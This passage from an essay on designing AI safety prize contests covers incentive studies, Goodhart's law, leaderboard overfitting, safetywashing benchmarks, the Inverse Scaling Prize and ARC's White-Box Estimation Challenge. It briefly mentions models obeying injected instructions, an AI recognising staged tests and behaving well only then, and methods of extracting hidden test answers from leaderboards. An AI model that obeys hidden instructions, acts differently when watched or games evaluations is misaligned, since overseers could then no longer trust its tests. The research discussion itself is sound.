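Splitting the money makes the safe project more attractive, because it is worthless under a single prize. This goes against the idea that bigger, more competitive prizes always make people cautious. Judged safety contests that divided their money widely, such as the one on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, which gave 32 main prizes, might have drawn bolder proposals with a single large prize. But those sponsors also wanted to find new researchers, and a newcomer who wins $5,000 may be more likely to stay in the field than one who narrowly misses $250,000.

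This result does not mean that every scored prize encourages bold work. In the earlier example of a $1,000,000 safety benchmark, the entrant also faced a single prize but preferred to tune a known method, because tuning was more likely to win. A single prize encourages bold work only if boldness improves the chance of coming first. Human judges can rank a project first because it is more ambitious, but a benchmark that gives deep and shallow solutions the same score offers no such advantage.

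The experiment also compares one kind of prize with another, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have done more novel work with a salary or without a contest.

### Tweaks and fresh starts in logo contests

Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied 122 contests on an online platform where small businesses and nonprofits ask freelance designers for a logo. The average contest lasted eight days, offered one $250 prize, and attracted 96 designs from 33 people. Sponsors could rate each design from one to five stars while the contest was open. Designers saw their own ratings and how many designs had earned each rating, but not the ratings of individual rival designs.

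Gross used image-comparison software to measure how closely each new design resembled the designer's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sponsors logged in to rate designs at irregular times, so he could separate the effect of a rating from that of talent by comparing designers who had just seen a five-star rating with designers whose five-star rating had not yet arrived. He found no sign that designers responded to ratings before seeing them.

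A top rating made designers experiment much less. After a first five-star rating, a designer without a top-rated rival typically submitted a near copy of the top-rated design, and the similarity score rose by about 0.9 compared with designers who had low ratings. Having a five-star rival reversed about half of this effect.

Gross explains this with a simple model. A designer's first logo has quality $\beta$. Copying it closely adds a second entry of the same quality. A fresh design has quality $\alpha\beta$ with probability $q$, and otherwise only $\beta/\alpha$. If the designer's two entries have total quality $T$ and the rivals' entries have total quality $\mu$, the chance of winning is

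$$\frac{T}{T + \mu}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 9$ and $q = 0.3$. These made-up values give the following chances of winning.

| Rivals' total quality ($\mu$) | Stop after one design | Tweak it | Try something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 64% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A designer in a strong position should tweak their existing design, because a failed experiment would waste the second entry. Against stronger rivals, a tweak probably won't be enough, so a new design is the better choice. Against overwhelming competition, a new design raises the chance of winning by less than 0.3 percentage points, worth about 70 cents in a $250 contest, so the designer should stop.

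The contests broadly followed this pattern. Leading designers were most likely to produce original work when they had roughly even odds against one rival of similar quality, and heavy competition led designers to stop submitting. Gross also asked professional designers to rate the five-star logos on a finer scale. The professionals rated original designs higher on average than tweaks but disagreed more about them, as we would expect if originality is risky but worthwhile.

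This suggests that a live leaderboard in a safety contest could have opposite effects on different people. Someone far ahead would have good reason to make small adjustments, as the critics fear, while someone closely matched with a strong rival would have more reason to try another method. If hundreds of good teams entered, many might give up.

It also conflicts with the theory from Bryan and colleagues, in which more competitors make firms more inclined to choose easy projects. Firms in that theory race to be first, but a logo sponsor picks a favourite after the deadline, so finishing early earns nothing. A safety prize would be more like the race if it went to the first entry past a threshold, and more like the logo contests if it went to the best entry on a fixed date.

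Logo design differs greatly from alignment theory. A designer can produce a completely different logo in an afternoon, but a different approach to the shutdown problem might take a year. Gross measured visual novelty, so even the entries he counted as most original may have used familiar ideas. The sponsors chose winners by taste, so these contests were judged prizes with running scores rather than scored prizes with fixed rules.

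### When a decent answer stops the search

Knowing what has already worked can also make people cautious. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) examines when accurate information about one project makes a group less likely to find a better one.

In their model, several people choose among projects of low, medium or high value, $L$, $M$ or $H$, which occur with probabilities $p_L$, $p_M$ and $p_H$. There are at least as many people as projects. People choose in turn in each of two rounds, and after the first round everyone learns the value of each project that somebody tried. Any number of people can share a project without reducing its value to the others.

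With no information at the start, people spread out. Every project has the same expected value, and by trying different ones they learn more for the second round. Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project has medium value. Nobody explores if

$$M - (p_L L + p_M M + p_H H) > p_H (H - M).$$

The left side is what a person gives up in the first round by trying an unknown project, and the right side is the expected second-round gain from having found a high-value one.

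Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example in which five people each choose twice among five projects. Each project is worth 0, 6 or 15, with probabilities of 70, 10 and 20 per cent, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average. If one project is known to be worth 6, a person who tries another loses an average of 2.4 now and gains an average of only 1.8 later. All five people therefore choose the known project both times, and the group earns 60. If they had known nothing, they would have tried all five projects first, with a 67 per cent chance of finding one worth 15, and the group would have earned about 73 on average.

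The information could help the group. If one person took the known project and the other four still explored, the group could expect about 77, more than it gets with no information. But each person would rather let someone else explore, since everyone can use what the explorers find.

The problem arises only when high-value projects are moderately rare. If they were common, people would look for one even when they had a decent alternative, and if they were extremely rare, the group would be right to settle for the medium-value project.

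In December 2024 Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this on 180 people from the University of Vienna's participant pool. They searched in groups of five for gems hidden behind five mountains. Each mountain had a 20 per cent chance of hiding a diamond, a 20 per cent chance of hiding a ruby and a 60 per cent chance of hiding a topaz, the least valuable gem. In some of the 720 rounds, the experimenters revealed one mountain's gem before anyone chose.

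Revealing a ruby reduced the share of hidden mountains that people explored by 38.6 percentage points, compared with revealing nothing. Groups shown a ruby were 56 per cent less likely to find a diamond when there was one, but earned only about 5 per cent less because rubies were still valuable. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect on earnings, exploration or discovery, and revealing a diamond greatly increased earnings.

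Rivalry changed the results. When a gem became worthless after three people had chosen its mountain, showing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, though people still explored less. When only one person could profit from each mountain, showing a gem made no significant difference to earnings, exploration or discovery.

### Genes that distracted researchers

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Their first example is Tangier disease, which causes very low HDL cholesterol. In 1982 scientists found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and much of the later research concentrated on it. The true cause was a different gene, ABCA1, which nobody identified until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, early research found only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and discovered the cause in 1991.

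Two diseases can't establish a pattern, so the researchers compared 5,519 diseases using a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease. Diseases with a middling lead by 2000 were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs came 1.7 years later on average. (The paper's introduction gives larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years.)

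Diseases with middling leads may simply have no strong genetic cause to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this using the fact that scientists tend to study human genes with close equivalents in laboratory mice first, because the experiments are cheaper. Some diseases therefore get a middling lead early because the gene involved happens to have a close mouse equivalent. These diseases also had fewer breakthroughs. The delay remained among diseases for which somebody eventually found a strong gene. It was not significant among the diseases that the most scientists were studying, which fits the experiment with rivals.

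This offers a different explanation for Wentworth's story about Bob. If Bob knows that debate produces modest results, it may be rational for him to continue and hope that someone else explores, even though the field would do better if more people tried something new. He need not be avoiding a hard problem or fooling himself about debate.

A public benchmark could have the same effect by showing everyone a method that works moderately well. Outside a contest, researchers can all build on that method and publish, much as several players could share a ruby. They can't all gain by copying the leader in a contest with one winner. The gem experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about benchmarks in ordinary research than about prizes for the top score. A contest might even weaken the effect if entrants care more about winning than about publishing afterwards.

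Hoelzemann and colleagues also suggest delaying the release of intermediate results unless they point to an especially valuable project. Delaney, by contrast, complained that prizes discourage people from sharing early results and failures. The gem experiment suggests treating the two differently. Showing a topaz did no significant harm, so a contest organiser might publish failed ideas at once, as the Alignment Research Center planned to do with its counterexamples, but wait before revealing how the current leader got a moderately good score.

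### What entrants would otherwise have done

Randomised experiments are direct evidence that the timing of rewards, the division of prizes and information about earlier results can change which approach people choose. They apply to scored prizes for AI safety researchers only by analogy, because the participants were running lemonade stands, hunting for gems or entering a biotechnology contest. The genetic research comes closest to showing how scientists choose subjects, but no sponsor offered those scientists a prize.

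The evidence on displacement is weaker still. Participants in the laboratory games had no other research to abandon. Gross could see when a designer stopped submitting, but not what that designer did next. Lists of past prizes don't help much either. AI Impacts records what each prize paid and whether anyone won it, but we can't infer from this what the entrants would have done without the prize.

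None of these studies measured displacement among AI safety researchers. Their results can help a sponsor predict how people will behave after entering a contest, but not whether they would otherwise have worked on a harder safety problem or on something unrelated to safety.

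## Whether a better contest score means safer AI

A contest could attract the right people, get them to try bold methods, and still give the prize to a system that is no safer than the others. This happens when a better score no longer means a safer system. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a metric can diverge from a goal.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

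In regressional Goodhart, measurement error makes the top score reflect luck as well as merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone, though the tallest players won't always be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant think every inexact metric has this problem.

If scoring errors are normally distributed, the top scorer is still the best choice. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough compared with very good entries, then among the top scorers, entries with higher scores tend to deliver less of what the sponsor wanted. Suppose honest methods differ by at most five points, but one entry in 100 happens to trigger a bug in the marking program that adds 30 points. In a contest with 1,000 entries, those that triggered the bug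 would take roughly the top ten places.

Extremal Goodhart happens when competition pushes the score beyond the range in which anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments for measuring wind speed that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limits, so the readings no longer predict damage in the same way. A contest on sycophancy might count how often a model disagrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Among ordinary models, those that disagree more may well be more honest. But a model with a perfect score might contradict everybody, including users who are right.

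Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers take more words. A contest organiser who therefore gave points for length would get longer answers but no more information.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat, with some doubt, a story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A sponsor who paid $100 for every flaw found in a safety tool might end up paying for flaws that the tool's own developers had planted.

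These effects often occur together, and they matter more when people put more effort into raising the metric.

### Overfitting to the test

Entrants can also raise their scores by learning about the particular test cases, which researchers call overfitting. A held-out test prevents this only while its answers stay secret, and a leaderboard can leak them.

Suppose the hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the leaderboard shows exact scores. If an entrant changes one answer and resubmits, the score moves by 0.1 percentage points, up if the new answer is right and down if it is wrong. By doing this for each question, the entrant can learn every answer in 1,000 resubmissions.

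An entrant could raise a score faster by guessing at random, filling in 400 answer sheets by coin toss and submitting them all. Each would score about 50 per cent, some slightly more and some slightly less by chance. The entrant could then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half and take the majority answer to each question. The resulting sheet would score about 69 per cent on the hidden test, even though the entrant never read the questions and would get only 50 per cent on new ones.

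Organisers often respond by rounding the scores or limiting how often people can submit. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call these measures poorly understood heuristics and propose a rule, also called the Ladder, for what the leaderboard reveals. As *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) explains, the Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a statistically significant margin, and otherwise keeps showing the previous best. An entrant who changes one answer at a time will see the same number whether the new answer is right or wrong, because 0.1 points is too small a change to count. A version of the Ladder also withstood an aggressive attack that an ordinary leaderboard cannot resist. Blum and Hardt report that the method worked well on real entries from a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website.

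The Ladder is weaker against someone with many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the leaderboard's error within $\epsilon$ takes a number of hidden cases that grows roughly as

$$\frac{M}{\epsilon^3},$$

where $M$ is the number of accounts. An organiser facing ten accounts instead of one would therefore need about ten times as many cases, and halving the error would take eight times as many. The Ladder also hides small improvements from honest entrants. Hendrycks and Woodside want researchers to be able to see gains of 1 per cent, so an organiser would need a large test to satisfy them and still protect the answers.

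Overfitting to a leaderboard seems less common in practice than these attacks suggest. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that a 2019 study of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants could test their models repeatedly on the same public data. Most entrants are presumably trying to build a better model, and on Kaggle they usually know that a separate private test will decide the winner.

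This is reassuring for safety contests that resemble Kaggle's, which are mostly prediction problems with plenty of test cases. Luck and special tricks can matter more in a contest with only a few cases, such as the three large models in Jane Street's backdoor puzzle. AI agents could also submit far more often than people did in 2019. Anderson-Cook (2019) warns in *How to Host a Data Competition* that without careful planning, the winners may fit the contest's data so closely that they don't solve the host's real problem.

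### Benchmarks that measure something else

Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if they test the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many well-known safety benchmarks mostly measured a model's general capability, and they examined this in *Safetywashing*. If so, a company could build a bigger model, watch its "safety" score rise, and claim progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Hendrycks, who had urged researchers to turn safety problems into metrics, co-wrote the paper.

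They first needed a measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight, then

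$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j.$$

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B, one of the strongest, scored 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. The correlation is 100 per cent if the two rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one reverses the other. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82 per cent. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low. A higher score always means a safer model in the table below.

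| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences that fooled older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
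| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that an algorithm generates | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

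Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Someone could have won a prize for the top score on TruthfulQA by entering a bigger model, without doing any safety research. A bigger model would not have helped on the sycophancy or biosecurity benchmarks, where more capable models did worse.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, though, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues accept this, and say only that a high correlation is a warning.

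It was hard to guess which benchmarks would pass. Two tests of image classifiers are both presented as measures of robustness. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, and its correlation with ordinary accuracy was 97.9 per cent. The other uses images with tiny deliberate changes, and its correlation was −41.8 per cent.

Small differences in the scoring rule can matter just as much. Suppose a sponsor wants models that know how confident to be, and gives the prize to the lowest Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of probabilities. Using the breakdown that Ren and colleagues give, the Brier score is

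$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[a(1-a)\right],$$

where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $a$ is how often it is right when it states that confidence. The first term measures whether the model's confidence is justified. The second mostly rewards being right more often.

| Model | Stated confidence | Actually right | First term | Second term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
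| Modest | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 95% | 0.0016 | 0.0475 | 0.0491 |

In this made-up example, the overconfident model wins easily, although only the modest model's confidence exactly matches its accuracy. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. A measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent, so the sponsor could fix this contest by dropping the second term.

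Another remedy is to make every entrant start from the same model, so that nobody can win by bringing a bigger one. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. In research on corrupted images, early metrics controlled for general ability, but later papers drifted away from them. Companies have also ignored warnings from a benchmark's makers. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions to compare with its ambiguous ones, and Google DeepMind reported its results on the unambiguous questions as a safety metric. But a contest sponsor, unlike a benchmark's makers, can disqualify entrants who break the rules, so a common starting model would probably work better in a contest than in ordinary research.

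Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. Their data don't establish this, because they left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as finding backdoors and understanding how models work internally. They also say that if the dangerous cases that theorists describe persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. Soares would agree, and would probably take it as a reason to distrust the benchmarks, whereas Ren and colleagues want researchers to build better ones.

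The correlations also describe the models available in 2024. Ren and colleagues think ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct from capability until models improved enough to handle them. They recommend rechecking benchmarks as training methods change. A sponsor could run this check on existing models before announcing a prize, and again before each new round.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

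A sponsor that wants to avoid problems that bigger models will solve anyway could pay people to find problems that bigger models make worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which Bowman had compared favourably with AI Alignment Awards, tried this in 2022. Open Philanthropy funded it, with up to $250,000 in prizes.

Language models learn by predicting the next word. If models that predict text better do worse at a task people want done, the training objective conflicts with what people want. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)* presents finding such tasks as a concrete way for newcomers to work on alignment. The organisers worried that researchers were testing alignment methods on the same few benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA, and could overfit to them. They also admitted that the contest might be a distraction, or might give people false confidence that language models were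 safe by default.

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize had to submit at least 300 examples of a task, explain why it mattered, and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers then tested the task on held-out private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to guard against entries that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of the questions in each winning task, because anyone could fake inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, by marking the right answers to an easy quiz as wrong. These people agreed with at least 98 per cent of the winning tasks' answers.

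The rubric covered the strength of the trend, the importance of the task, how novel or surprising it was, how well the examples covered it, and whether the result was reproducible and held across different models. The contest was a judged prize with a large measured component, because a computer could measure the strength of the trend but judges had to decide whether a task was important.

The contest ran from June to October 2022 in two rounds, and first-round entrants could use the feedback to improve their entries for the second. The organisers received 99 submissions, some of them repeats.

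| Prize | Amount | Planned | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | $100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | $20,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Third | $5,000 | 10 | 11 |

At those amounts, the winners received $55,000 and the organisers did not award the other $195,000. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* explains that no entry deserved the grand prize because none revealed a robust, major problem with long-term relevance. McKenzie and colleagues add that many tasks showed inverse scaling without sufficiently demonstrating that the failure would matter in the real world. So entrants could produce demonstrable results but struggled to produce important ones. Because the organisers judged importance separately, they didn't have to award the $100,000 grand prize to the entry with the steepest inverse scaling.

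Even some of the winning tasks had flaws. In Modus Tollens, models had to recognise a valid logical argument, and accuracy in most model families fell from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero as model size increased. A reader pointed out that the correct answer was always "yes". A model family could therefore show this drop by switching from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no", whether or not its logic had got worse. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

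### When the trends reversed

In November 2022, the month after entries closed, researchers at Google released the first version of *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which showed that some of the trends didn't last. They tested PaLM, a family of models whose largest member used about five times as much computing power in training as any model in the contest. A later version of the paper covered all 11 winning tasks. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose again in the largest one on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. OpenAI later gave the contest's organisers results for GPT-4 on five tasks, and published its own result for Hindsight Neglect.

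| Winning task | What the model has to do | As PaLM grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Fell, then rose | No result |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Fell, then rose | Poor |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid argument | Fell, then rose | Good |
| NeQA | Notice the word "not" in a question | Fell, then rose | No result |
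| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Fell, then rose | No result |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome | Fell, then rose | Good |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a sum after misleading examples | Rose | Good |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Fell | No result |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore an instruction hidden in the text | Fell | No result |
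| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Fell | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that helps answer a question | Fell | Good |

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that a model may perform instead. In one NeQA question, the model must choose whether a beagle is not a type of "dog" or "pigeon". A small model answers at random and is right half the time. A medium-sized model has learned that beagles are dogs but fails to account for the "not", so it picks "dog" with high confidence. A large enough model accounts for the "not" and answers correctly. If this is correct, some of the problems the contest found were problems of medium-sized models.

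The reversals didn't mean that the problems were solved. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, and on NeQA even the best model did little better than chance. The results also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues put one worked example before each question, performance no longer fell steadily as models grew on any of the four remaining tasks.

Trends can also reverse for the worse. On Prompt Injection, several model families improved at first, as they learned to do the basic task, and then got worse as they became more likely to obey the hidden instruction. McKenzie and colleagues expected this type of problem to last. Four years later, Gray Swan is still paying people to get AI agents to obey hidden instructions, so the problem has outlasted the models in the contest. This doesn't show whether larger models are still more vulnerable.

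The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability changed even more. In early experiments, larger models gave fewer truthful answers, and the contest's organisers cited the benchmark as an example of inverse scaling. In Ren and colleagues' 2024 study, it had one of the highest positive correlations with capability. Some of that change came from training models to be helpful in conversation, but the correlation was still 69.7 per cent among models without such training. A prize for truthfulness that seemed well designed in 2022 could have been rewarding general capability two years later.

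When a result shows that today's models fail at something, its usefulness depends on how long those models stay typical. Snyder's impossibility proof for the shutdown problem doesn't have this weakness, because no new model can make it false. It might become irrelevant if people build AI systems that don't fit its assumptions, but someone would have to show that those systems don't fit them.

### Replacing a metric in time

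A metric that will eventually fail can still be useful before then. McKenzie and colleagues compare inverse scaling to training a model to score well with an automated judge. At first, the judge's score and the quality of the answers both improve. With more training, the score keeps rising while the quality falls. If safety benchmarks behave the same way, a sponsor could get real progress from a flawed benchmark by stopping early enough.

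Contests can also draw attention to good methods that researchers have overlooked. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report on three machine learning contests, points out that people writing papers tend to focus on methods they invented, because journals and conferences expect novelty. Contestants use whatever they think will win. This supports the critics' view that scored prizes don't especially reward new ideas, but it also means that a contest can compare existing methods more fairly.

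The Inverse Scaling Prize awarded $55,000 and produced 11 datasets. The winning tasks helped researchers discover that scaling trends can reverse, and McKenzie and colleagues used them to propose four general causes of inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later took up the same question for models that reason before they answer, and built tasks on which more reasoning makes them less accurate. Researchers have therefore continued to study the contest's question, even though many of its results have not lasted.

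Sponsors may struggle to know when to stop, because the score keeps going up. They need other evidence, such as results on a second benchmark that entrants never see, or a check on whether ordinary bigger models have started to do well without any safety work. They could also use opponents who adapt, since Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of adversarial examples may be more prone to safetywashing than attacks that respond to the model.

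Replacing the metric is also awkward in a contest, because a sponsor can't fairly change the test halfway through. The sponsor can run short rounds with a new test for each, but short rounds favour work that people can finish quickly. A sponsor who wants a theorist to spend three years on a problem needs a test that will still be useful at the end, and few benchmarks built around current models are likely to last that long.

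## The White-Box Estimation Challenge, a theory problem run as a scored contest

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center turned part of its theoretical research into a contest, working with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants to the White-Box Estimation Challenge predict the average output of a neural network from its weights. Because the test is mathematical, it doesn't go out of date when new models arrive. Most of the prize money goes to the best scores, whereas experts judged the center's 2022 prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge. The center called its earlier prize problems either more educational or less central to its agenda than this one.

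### Predicting behaviour from weights

The center eventually wants to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Developers could look for such situations by running the system on a huge number of inputs, but a highly intelligent system might recognise that a situation was staged and behave well. Developers also have the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to every input. The center hopes to use them to calculate what the system would do, an approach it calls mechanistic estimation.

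Nobody can yet do this well for trained networks, even tiny ones. The center therefore started with networks with random weights, and plans to adapt its methods to each step of training. One of its researchers argued that a trained network keeps all the mess of a random one and adds structure, so someone who can't analyse the random network has little hope of analysing the trained one.

A random network has no goals and can't deceive anyone, so the contest is far from the question that motivates it. One reader said that trained networks would make a more motivating contest. A member of the center replied that entrants could then use a lot of computing power to fit a predictor to many example networks, and that mechanistic methods would struggle to beat that predictor. The need for a useful score therefore gave the organisers another reason to stay with the simpler problem.

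### Sampling and calculation

Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, then replaces any negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$h^{(0)} = X, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \max\left(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)},\, 0\right).$$

The inputs $X$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer. Entrants write a program that takes the weights and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer, $\mathbb{E}[h^{(L)}_i(X)]$. The organisers compare these estimates with reference answers, which they get by running each network on a very large number of random inputs.

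A tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, illustrates the two main approaches. Its first layer calculates $a = \max(x_1, 0)$ and $b = \max(x_2, 0)$, and its output is $\max(a - b, 0)$. The simplest way to estimate the average output is sampling: running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. The output has a variance of about 0.261, so the expected squared error after $N$ runs is $0.261/N$.

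A mechanistic method uses formulas instead. The variance of $a$ is 0.341, and so is the variance of $b$, so $a - b$ has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If $a - b$ followed a bell curve, the average output would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.682}{2\pi}} \approx 0.329.$$

The true average is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.282. The formula is 17 per cent too high because $a$ and $b$ are both zero a quarter of the time, so $a - b$ doesn't follow a bell curve. The formula's squared error is about 0.0022, which sampling would match after about 117 runs.

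In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so the total is usually much closer to a bell curve. The center also corrects for the remaining difference using cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first two are the mean and variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth reflects how often extreme values occur. The center's method, cumulant propagation, calculates how these numbers change from one layer to the next.

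The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this works well for ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the kind of layered network described above.) The center's best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computing. But small errors build up from layer to layer, so the methods break down in deeper networks.

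### The budget and the prizes

In Phase 1 of the contest, each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and entrants could use $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ arithmetic operations per network. Running the network once takes about $2 \times 256^2 \times 32$, or 4.2 million, operations, so the budget would pay for about 65,000 runs. The score is

$$\text{mean squared error} \times \max\left(0.1,\, \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

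where $C$ is the computing used and $B$ is the budget. A lower score is better.

If someone using plain sampling halves the number of runs, the error doubles but $C/B$ halves, so the score stays the same. Once the program uses less than a tenth of the budget, reducing $C$ further doesn't lower the score. Entrants therefore can't improve their scores simply by sampling more, so they have to get more accuracy from each operation.

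AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists the prizes for both phases.

| Prize | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, first place | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Best score, second place | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Best score, third place | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The organisers also offered community awards, typically of $500 to $5,000, for useful feedback and public write-ups.

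The Alignment Research Center chooses the winner of the algorithmic contribution prize at its own discretion. It says in its guidelines that it is less interested in heavy reliance on "sampling, fine-tuned constants, careful performance optimization, and opaque LLM-optimized code", with an exception for clever sampling methods based on interesting facts about the network's structure.

Judges choose the winner of this prize, but the score still matters. They will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, and they want to reward the new mechanistic ideas that improved performance most. A promising idea that doesn't yet work well may therefore get less attention.

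### Sampling takes the lead

The center allowed any method but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. In a warm-up round with eight-layer networks, the best entries seemed to be variants of the center's own cumulant method, combined with small learned networks. The organisers then quadrupled the depth for Phase 1, which they expected to favour people who took the mechanistic analysis further.

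Many entrants turned to sampling instead. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. These methods improved on plain sampling by choosing inputs carefully. For example, *[Phase 1 write-up] Variance reduction beats closure refinement* adjusted the random inputs so that their averages and correlations matched the theoretical values, which roughly halved the error.

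Some of the strongest published entries used a special property of these networks. Because the layers add no constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output. An input's length $R$ is also independent of its direction $U$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[h(X)] = \mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}[h(U)].$$

Mathematicians already have a formula for $\mathbb{E}[R]$, so entrants only need to average over directions. Several teams used the same 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions and their opposites. Lines from different sets always meet at about 86 degrees, so the directions are spread very evenly.

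*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the fullest account of these methods. Its author, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311 in Phase 1, used a language model to help digest the other entrants' write-ups. The table gives some of the scores entrants reported, in units of $10^{-7}$.

| Method | Phase 1 public score |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread directions with a calculated correction (Team Puffi) | 0.91 |
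| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| New mechanistic method (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |
| Organisers' simple mechanistic example | 66 |

Team Puffi appears twice because it submitted different work for different prizes. In *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, the team admitted that its mechanistic entry did not score well, but said it had wanted to work on that side of the problem. It also wrote up a separate entry in case that one scored near the top. The mechanistic entry used algebra from cosmology to change how the calculation approximates the fourth cumulant. On 30 new networks, its error was 77 per cent lower than that of the center's third-cumulant method, but still about eight times that of sampling with evenly spread directions.

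This is the contest's clearest evidence that the prize rule affected what people tried. The team improved the theory that the center cares about under one rule and used a method that scored 18 times better under the other. We can't be sure that the $10,000 prize caused the mechanistic work, since the team may have found it interesting anyway, but someone chasing only the score would have had little reason to submit it.

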